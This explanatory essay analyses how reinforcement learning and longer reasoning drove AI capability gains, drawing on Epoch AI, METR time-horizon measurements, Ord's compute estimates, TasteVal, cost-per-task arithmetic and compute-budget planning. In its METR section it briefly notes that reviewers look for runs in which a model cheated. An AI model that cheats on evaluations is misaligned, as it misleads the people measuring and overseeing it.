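Among the Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved the most over its predecessor. It scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the October 2024 update of 3.5 Sonnet), which had gained only 2.9 points over the model before it.

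The pattern holds over a longer period at OpenAI. Its loss curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the public ECI score of its models rose from 125.8 to 152.0.

However, none of these comparisons isolates RL. Two models with the same loss may not share a base model, and OpenAI measured loss only on code. If OpenAI had continued pre-training a model on mathematics and science papers, the model could have improved in those subjects without predicting code any better. The companies may also have changed the worked examples they use after pre-training and before RL.

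The reasoning models also used more tokens on each question. Epoch AI's table lists o1 and o3 at their high reasoning settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, whereas GPT-4o answered without a long chain of thought. RL taught the later models to use those extra tokens well, so it accounts for part of the gap. But the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, and a comparison at equal cost per answer would show a smaller gap.

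For the AECI, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which makes comparisons between the companies unreliable. This doesn't affect the ranking of GPT-4.5 below o3, since both come from OpenAI. The public scores also rank GPT-4.5 below o3, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. But those scores aren't fully independent evidence, because Anthropic took most of the roughly 300 models in the AECI from Epoch's public data, according to notes on Epoch AI and its index.

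DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and the March 2025 update of its general model V3 are known to share a base model, so comparing them is a check on how much RL adds. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 136.5, the original R1 139.3 and the May 2025 version of R1 141.7. These gaps are much smaller than the one between GPT-4o and o1, and the intervals overlap. They probably understate what RL adds, because DeepSeek had already used techniques from R1 in the updated V3. Still, they are a good reason not to credit RL with all 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

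### Did progress speed up?

If RL and long reasoning matter as much as these pairs suggest, progress across the industry should have quickened when companies adopted them. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers looked for such a change in four measures:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index that they built from several mathematics benchmarks;
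- an index based on WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual data sets.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so they judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early models, measured its error on models from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, and their main conclusions held in all four.

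Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so their time horizon doubled in a third to half the time.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether progress moved to a new steady rate or keeps getting faster. The difference matters for forecasts because a steady rate adds the same number of index points every year, while several of the other curves add more each year than the last.

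The timing fits the release of reasoning models reasonably well. Epoch AI had earlier found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024, the month after OpenAI released the first version of o1. That acceleration matches the release more closely than the ECI's break in April does.

Better base models are an unlikely explanation at OpenAI, whose models' loss barely changed during this period, except for GPT-4.5. But within the same few months, companies began using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and using more computation for each answer. The trends don't show how much each change contributed, and Epoch AI warns that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't exact.

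The three accelerating measures are also not independent of each other. Much of the mathematics index comes from Epoch AI's own test results, which also feed into the ECI, and all three give heavy weight to programming and mathematics. A program can check a numerical answer or run a test suite in seconds, so companies have found it easiest to build RL environments in these fields. Progress may have sped up much less in work that nobody can grade automatically, such as legal advice or choosing a research topic.

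WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such tight conditions. That would make sense if much of what models learned from RL was how to work through a long series of tool calls, a skill they can hardly use in WeirdML. But the index covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a real break could easily go unnoticed.

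### How the gains grow with compute

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL makes poor use of extra compute. He estimated that ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as much compute on each answer.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against the compute used for answering. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but each seems to cover a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises from about 33 to 66 per cent on the RL chart and from about 20 to 80 per cent on the other. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raises accuracy by about 17 percentage points for RL and 30 for answering.

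The RL line is roughly half as steep as the line for answering compute, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Multiplying RL compute by k therefore has the same effect as multiplying answering compute by the square root of k. For example, a tenfold increase in RL compute matches about a 3.2-fold increase in answering compute. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 100 times as much answering compute, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

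Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, or 15.5 points for each tenfold step, close to the earlier figure. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On a software benchmark and a science benchmark, o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This comparison is weaker evidence because it supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord inferred from the rule itself.

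Ord also divided the benefit of RL into two parts. A reasoning model does somewhat better than its base model when both write the same number of tokens. It can also benefit from a much longer chain of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, and this second effect was much larger. That suggests a good part of the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 came from longer answers that RL had made useful.

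Ord used these ratios to estimate how much more compute would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times as much pre-training compute. His estimate was 1,000 times as much compute per answer, or a million times as much compute for RL. RL had delivered large gains for little added compute only because companies started from such small amounts of it, and he expected such gains to run out after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

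The figure of a million is much less certain than the threefold figure because it is the product of several rough ratios. Even the threefold figure is based mainly on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and may not apply to long tasks. In the earlier example of 300 steps, halving the error rate per step from 1 to 0.5 per cent more than quadrupled the number of finished tasks. On a task of ten steps, the same improvement would only raise the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. RL that makes a model slightly more reliable could therefore help much more on long projects than AIME scores suggest.

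Ord's slopes also describe particular training recipes, and recipes improve. The most thorough published study of this is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a paper from October 2025 by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to compare recipes, and found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

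R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If the pass rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 80 per cent and B is 1, the pass rate is 50 per cent at C_mid, about 75 per cent at ten times that compute and 79 per cent at a hundred times. The middle of such a curve looks straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, and Ord also took his lines to be the middle of a larger S-curve.

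Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training recipe raise the ceiling on performance, while others only help the model approach it with less compute. With their best recipe, they could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages. Larger models reached a higher ceiling, as did models allowed to write longer answers, although the latter learned more slowly at first. This supports Ord's view that more RL on a fixed model and recipe brings diminishing returns, but it also means that a company can delay them by improving the recipe or starting from a better base model.

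Progress since then has not slowed as Ord expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't refute Ord's exchange rate between RL and answering compute, because base models also improved quickly in 2026. His forecast assumed that growth in pre-training compute had stalled, but the loss curves show that base models started improving again soon afterwards, whether through larger runs or better recipes.

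### The objection from learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, raised a different objection in December 2025. AI companies were paying for RL environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in a spreadsheet. People don't need to practise with every program they might use before starting a job, because they learn as they work. Patel argued that if models will soon be able to do the same, training them in one skill after another is pointless. If they won't, AI that can replace human workers is still a long way off, since so much of a job is specific to one workplace. He gave the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. No company will build a training environment for every small judgement like this.

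One reply is that RL can produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how models can learn on the job. Patel found this implausible because the researcher would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, while lacking a learning ability that children have. That argument looks weaker now that AI systems without this ability have done original, groundbreaking work in mathematics, though nobody has yet used one to work out how models can learn on the job.

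Results from 2026 also count against the claim that training in advance is pointless. The time horizon METR measured was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A model has not worked on any of these projects before, so it must either already have the necessary skills or learn them during the task. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, as one would expect if skills learned in checkable environments carry over to other work. Better base models could explain some of that progress too.

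Patel's two alternatives also leave out a middle case, in which RL on long tasks already trains a limited kind of learning on the job. To finish a task that would take a person 27 hours in an unfamiliar program, a model has to find out how the program is organised, keep notes and drop ideas that fail, and RL rewards all of this. If a more general method of learning on the job arrives, practice with a particular spreadsheet program will lose much of its value, but the habit of testing its own work will probably still help the model.

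His objection is stronger about what happens after a task ends. An employee who has spent a year in a laboratory remembers which dots turned out to be macrophages. A model keeps what it learned during a rollout only if its harness saves notes or its developer trains it on the results. METR's tests can't measure this, because they treat each task separately. A better test would give a model a hundred related jobs from one workplace, let it keep its notes, and see whether it does the last ten faster and more accurately than the first ten.

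## Measuring and improving efficiency on long tasks

A company that invests in long tasks wants its models to finish more of the work customers set, at a lower cost per finished task. Greater reliability helps with both, because fewer attempts fail and the company pays for failed attempts too.

### Reliability over many steps

The success rates given earlier for 300-step tasks come from a simple formula. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability q, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the task with probability

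P = q^n

Setting P to 0.5 gives the task length that the model completes half the time, n = ln 0.5 / ln q. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right reaches about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5 per cent right reaches about 138. The difference of half a percentage point doubles the length, though it would hardly show on a test of single steps. Customers who need higher reliability are limited to much shorter tasks. The model that completes 138-step tasks half the time can manage only about 21 steps if it has to succeed nine times out of ten.

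The formula leaves out recovery from errors. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and the length of task it completes in half its attempts rises from 69 steps to about 693. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate, although the repairs take extra steps.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If every run were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result on only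 about 3 per cent of tasks, instead of two-thirds. For the most part GPT-5 either could do a task or couldn't, so its time horizon reflected which problems it could solve at least as much as how long it could work without making a mistake.

### METR's November 2026 update

The time horizon is still the best-known public measure of progress on long tasks. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Models then attempt the same tasks within limits on tokens and time, and reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

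p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The rise from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers is 4.75 doublings, which would take about 17 months at that pace. The rise is therefore reasonably consistent with the doubling time, although the two come from different sets of tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

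Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure doesn't cover this kind of work, though models are improving at it too.

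### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

One reason is a shortage of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. If a model fails only three of the 31 long tasks and one of the three turns out to be broken, its failure rate on them falls by about a third.

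With so few failures, the choice of statistical method matters more. In a March research note, METR (2026) describes a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting method that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older ones.

The human times are uncertain too, especially for tasks that few people have completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of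 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more of METR's data.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent progress, which is measured in hours.

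A larger dispute is how well these tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of the same models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

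Part of the gap is to be expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human completion times come from people new to each project. An employee who knows the code may finish much faster, so the same task would count as shorter. The extrapolated horizons are also not METR's own measurements. But none of this clearly explains the slower growth, which is the more serious part of Naam's objection. Until more companies publish comparable figures, METR's doubling time is good evidence about well-specified software tasks but much weaker evidence about a company's everyday research.

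### The cost of a completed task

A time horizon doesn't show what the work costs. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, recommends counting all the costs of an attempt, such as the experiments an agent runs. It also describes a simple measure from Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, who divide the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. With the cost of checking added, this becomes

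cost per completed task = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

The formula assumes that the customer checks every attempt, that the check is always right, and that each retry has the same chance of success as the first. A model with a 30 per cent success rate then needs 3.33 attempts on average, and one with an 80 per cent success rate needs 1.25.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
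| Model cost per attempt | $10 | $2 |
| Success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Cost per completed task, free checking | $12.50 | $6.67 |
| Cost per completed task, $5 checking | $18.75 | $23.33 |

The cheap model costs less per finished task when checking is free, for instance when an existing test suite can do it. It costs more when an engineer's review costs $5 per attempt, because the customer pays for an average of 3.33 reviews per finished task. The two models break even at a checking cost of $2.80 per attempt, where each finished task costs $16. An hour of expert review would cost far more than $2.80, so reliability often matters more to a customer than the price of tokens.

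GPT-5's results show why one should be careful about assuming that retries are independent. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. It succeeds on 50 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. If retries were independent, that would rise to 75 per cent after two attempts and 88 per cent after three. Instead, it would rise to only 58 and 63 per cent, and no number of retries would take it past 67. After a few failed attempts, a customer does better to give the task to a stronger model or a person. Erol and colleagues allow for this by choosing the cheapest model or human expert separately for each problem.

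Another way to compare agents with people is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The Decoder explains that the agent is the better buy below that budget and the person above it. METR says that agents tend to do better with small budgets, while people make better use of large ones. METR's first results came from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder calls them underwhelming but says the newest models could change that.

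Ord also worries that the cost of running the best agents may be rising faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If so, the agents are becoming less competitive with human labour even as their time horizons grow, and part of that growth comes from higher spending. METR quotes a 2026 paper in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls dramatically over time, but the cost of frontier performance keeps rising. So Ord is right that a rising time horizon need not mean cheaper work at the frontier, although customers who are content with last year's level of ability do pay less.

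### TasteVal and the efficient use of experiments

Experiments can be the scarce resource in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", meaning how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting pre-training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

They separated this skill from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

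The main score, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a result that takes the expert the full 40 hours would take the model about 17. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and o1 scored 0.07. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including chip time, and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of salary. This is evidence against the idea that strong agents are already too expensive to compete with people, at least on tasks like these.

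Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good result has therefore recently improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

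The gap between these two rates partly reflects diminishing returns within a project. Suppose an expert gets to 95 per cent of the final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 95 per cent after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100 per cent in the same time has a multiplier of 1. A small gain in quality near the expert's level can thus double the multiplier, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from models approaching that level.

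Better base models may also be part of the explanation. The trend breaks at GPT-5.2, the last model before OpenAI's loss began to drop. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test for a connection, and many of the later models come from Anthropic, whose loss shows a less clear change of pace. Still, the timing is a reason not to credit all progress on long tasks to RL and harnesses.

The tasks are also easier than frontier research in that the researcher can quickly get a reliable score for each idea. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so a fair comparison could look better for the model. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

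Some weaknesses appeared even under good conditions. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much results varied between identical runs. The strongest experts measured this variation first, then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human submissions.

### Reasoning effort

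Many models let the user choose how long they reason before acting. More reasoning costs more per attempt but can lower the cost of a finished task. In the earlier example, suppose extra reasoning raises the cheap model's cost from $2 to $3 per attempt and its success rate from 30 to 50 per cent. If checking is free, the cost of a finished task falls only slightly, from $6.67 to $6. If each check costs $5, it falls from $23.33 to $16, which is now less than with the expensive model.

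Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort on six of their tasks, and its compute multiplier rose with each increase in effort. Thinking is worthwhile here because a model that correctly predicts that an idea will fail can skip the experiment and save chip time.

### Shorter reasoning

Developers can also train a model to reach the same answer with fewer tokens. A simple method is to subtract a small length penalty from the reward during RL. If the penalty is 0.05 for every 10,000 tokens, a successful rollout of 20,000 tokens earns 0.9 and one of 60,000 earns 0.7, so the model learns to produce shorter solutions. The penalty should apply only to successes. Otherwise, when every rollout in a group fails, the shortest failure gets the highest reward and the model learns to stop early on hard tasks. Even then, the penalty can make a model check its work less, and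 checking matters more as tasks get longer.

The evidence on how many tokens newer models save is mixed. METR quotes two studies from 2026. Linus Folkerts and colleagues found that newer models made more progress per token early in simulated cyber attacks. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to greater reliability and a wider range of solvable tasks, and less to efficiency. Neither result isolates the effect of training for shorter reasoning, but together they suggest that saving tokens has contributed less to progress than succeeding more often.

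### Memory and context management

A model retains nothing between calls, so by default the harness sends the entire record of the task with every request. If each of 300 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final record is 300,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 45 million tokens in total because each request repeats all the earlier steps.

Prompt caching avoids most of this repetition by storing the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed. It works only if the beginning of the record stays exactly the same, so a harness that inserts the current time at the top would prevent the model from reusing those calculations. After Jaffe and Sherburn made a minimal change to their harness to use caching better, the cost of running the model under test fell about fivefold in preliminary experiments, with no difference in measured performance.

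A harness can also shorten the record by replacing old steps with a summary, or by having the model keep notes in a file and look them up when needed. This lets a task continue past the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. But a summary may leave out information the model needs later, such as a failed attempt, and changing the record means rebuilding the cache.

### Parallel agents

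Running several agents at once saves time more often than money. Four simultaneous, independent attempts by the cheap model cost $8 and have a 76 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Running the attempts one after another and stopping at the first success gives the same chance for an average of $5.07, but may take four times as long. In both cases the company needs a reliable way to recognise a successful attempt. Copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same tasks, so their attempts are not fully independent.

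Agents can instead divide a task among themselves if its parts are largely independent. Coordination adds work, since each agent has to read what the others have done. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six frontier models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing, either alone or in teams. The teams cost more, and their proposals were not clearly better overall. The evidence is modest because other models judged the proposals, and it concerns planning research rather than carrying it out.

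TasteVal compares single-agent and multi-agent work on complete projects. Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it designed and coded the experiments itself (a compute multiplier of 0.80) as when it passed its designs to a second copy (0.84). Working alone cost $101 per run, while the two-copy setup, which also used several smaller helpers, cost $190. Jaffe and Sherburn chose that setup to isolate research taste rather than to save money, so a multi-agent system designed for efficiency might do better.

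### Better harnesses

A harness can also change how a model spends its time. In the standard TasteVal harness, a model may sit idle while an experiment runs. Jaffe and Sherburn built a version that kept Opus 5.0 working until either it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model read more widely, and it often predicted results and wrote down conditions for stopping an experiment.

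With this harness, Opus 5.0 used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero or negative. If the gain is real, the trade would be poor for experiments on a single chip but excellent for those on thousands of chips, where the model's reasoning costs little compared with the chip time.

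### Distillation

Distillation transfers ability from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student, which then costs less on every task. In its simplest form, the teacher attempts many tasks, the company keeps the attempts that pass a check, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. A company with access to the teacher's probabilities can go further and train the student to match them at every position, by minimising

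Σ p_teacher(v) ln [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. If the teacher gives "file" a probability of 0.6 and "folder" 0.3, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas ordinary text contains only one of them at that position.

On long tasks, a student model trained only on successful attempts may fail to recover from its own mistakes. Developers can address this by having the student attempt the task and the teacher model supply its probabilities at each token the student writes. The student then gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL might give it only a single pass or fail at the end.

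DeepSeek compared the two approaches on the same 32-billion-parameter base model in its January 2025 report on R1. Large-scale RL brought the model to 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while training it on text produced by R1 instead brought it to 72.6 per cent. The result covers only short mathematics problems and one RL recipe, but it shows how much a small model can gain from the work that went into a large one. The saving depends on the company already having a strong teacher. Distillation therefore makes an expensive base model more valuable, because its cost can be spread over every smaller model that learns from it.

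## Dividing a compute budget

A company with a fixed amount of computing power can estimate how much each use would take. The main input is N, the number of parameters the network uses for each token. Many large networks use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI's model, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion per token, so its N is 35 billion.

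### What each token costs

To process or generate a token, the network multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so serving a token to a customer takes about 2N FLOPs, where N is the number of active parameters.

Pre-training also includes this forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how the loss depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs. Each of those two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N per pre-training token.

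In RL, the model first generates a rollout at 2N per token, using software built for fast generation. This software doesn't save the intermediate values a backward pass needs, so the training software runs the finished rollout through the model again, forward and backward, for another 6N per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts the total as 8N per token.

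Many recipes use more compute because they also run each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. *sGPO* (2026) puts the total for such a recipe at about 10N. If the grader is a language model of the same size, reading each rollout once adds 2N.

The 8N figure also assumes that the model trains on everything it generates, which is often false. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two activities separately:

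RL compute = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

Total compute per token the model learns from can be much higher than total compute per generated token. In an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model in *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89 per cent of the FLOPs, because the training method discards any group of rollouts that all earned the same reward. That share implies that the model trained on only about 4 per cent as many tokens as it processed while generating. Total compute was therefore about 55N FLOPs per token the model learned from, compared with about 2.2N per generated token.

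### What the formulas leave out

The formulas count only the work done with the weights. A model also compares each new token with the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes more compute as the text grows. In a network of about 120 billion parameters with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, ordinary attention adds about 4 million FLOPs per earlier token to the work of processing the next one. After 60,000 tokens, attention uses as much compute as the 2N for the weights, and after 300,000 it uses five times as much. Developers limit this by using kinds of attention that need less compute, but 2N can still be a serious underestimate for long tasks.

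FLOPs also don't measure how long the machines are busy. During pre-training, a chip can process thousands of tokens of known text at once. During generation, each new token in a rollout needs its own pass through the network, and for each pass the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored record of the text from memory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope treats these fetches as a limit on speed separate from the arithmetic. When they are the bottleneck, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. SemiAnalysis describes another source of waste in simple RL systems, where the machines that update the weights have to wait for those producing rollouts.

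*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that companies get 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in RL. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10 per cent. At the middle of these ranges, one FLOP of RL takes between two and seven times as much chip time as one FLOP of pre-training.

### One budget, two plans

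Suppose a company has 4.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for a new model, a little under half the 10^26 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below. It could spend everything on pre-training a network with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

Or it could pre-train a network a quarter of that size on the same text, for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and use the remaining 3.6 × 10^25 for RL. At 8 × 10^11 FLOPs per RL token, that is enough for 45 trillion tokens.

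| | Large base model | Small model, heavy RL |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| RL tokens | none | 45 trillion |
| Loss predicted by Hoffmann's formula | 1.814 | 1.841 |
| FLOPs per token served | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |

In practice nobody would skip RL altogether, because a raw base model only continues text. One per cent of the budget would cover 150 billion RL tokens on the large model, so a company could give it some RL without changing the comparison much.

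Each token from the large model costs four times as much to serve. For customers with long tasks, the relevant cost is

compute per completed task = 2N × (tokens per attempt) / (success rate)

The large model therefore uses less compute per completed task only if it uses less than a quarter of the tokens the small model does, counting those in failed attempts. Suppose the small model uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so it averages 400,000 tokens per completed task. The large model must then average fewer than 100,000. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it must use fewer than 80,000 tokens per attempt.

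That target is hard to meet, because RL also teaches the small model to waste fewer tokens. But if the small model can't complete a task however many cheap attempts it makes, the large model is the better choice at any price the customer is willing to pay.

Plans that use equal FLOPs can also differ in cost. Denain and Wu assume that a chip-hour costs $2.25 and that pre-training runs at 25 per cent of peak speed, which puts the large-model plan at about $121 million. If RL runs at 10 per cent of peak speed, the RL-heavy plan costs about $258 million. If the company fixed its spending at $121 million instead of fixing its FLOPs, the small model would get about 18 trillion RL tokens rather than 45 trillion.

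### What shifts the division

**Volume of use.** Serving the large model uses as much compute as training it once customers have consumed 60 trillion tokens. The small model reaches that point at 240 trillion. A company that expects heavier use gains more from a small model and from training that reduces the tokens needed per task. Suppose another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs of RL cut the small model's average from 400,000 to 300,000 tokens per completed task. Each task would then take 2 × 10^16 fewer FLOPs, so the savings would equal the extra training compute after 600 million tasks. A popular coding assistant might reach that number, but a specialised research model probably wouldn't. Savings matter more when chips are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending.

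Pre-training needs good text, but the supply on the web is growing much more slowly than compute. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied what to do when text is fixed and compute is plentiful. Repeating the text more often or enlarging the network eventually made the model memorise its training data. When they made weight decay, a technique that keeps the weights small, about 30 times stronger than usual, loss kept falling as they enlarged the network. A company short of text can therefore still use more compute for pre-training, but the resulting model is larger and costs more to serve.

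RL also faces a shortage of tasks that a program can check. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that turned 450,000 code changes from GitHub into 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in 20. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the 45 trillion RL tokens in the example would make 450 million rollouts, or more than 18,000 for each task in a set that size.

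That would be a poor use of the compute. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and the problems. At 64 rollouts per task, with each task used once, the RL-heavy plan would need about seven million tasks. Companies can reuse old tasks or make new ones by having a model plant bugs in working programs, but they also buy many. Kourabi and Patel put the price of an imitation website for training agents at about $20,000. A company that can't get enough good tasks should put more of its budget into pre-training.

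Pre-training needs many chips in close communication, because they all work on one set of weights. RL rollouts don't depend on each other, so a company can generate them on separate groups of machines. But each group needs enough fast memory for the whole network, including the parameters that are inactive for a given token. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 was among the largest flagship models, argues that efficiently serving a model with several trillion parameters takes several terabytes of this memory in each tightly connected group of chips. A company without that hardware has a strong reason to keep its model small and do more RL, even if a larger base model would learn more from the same text.

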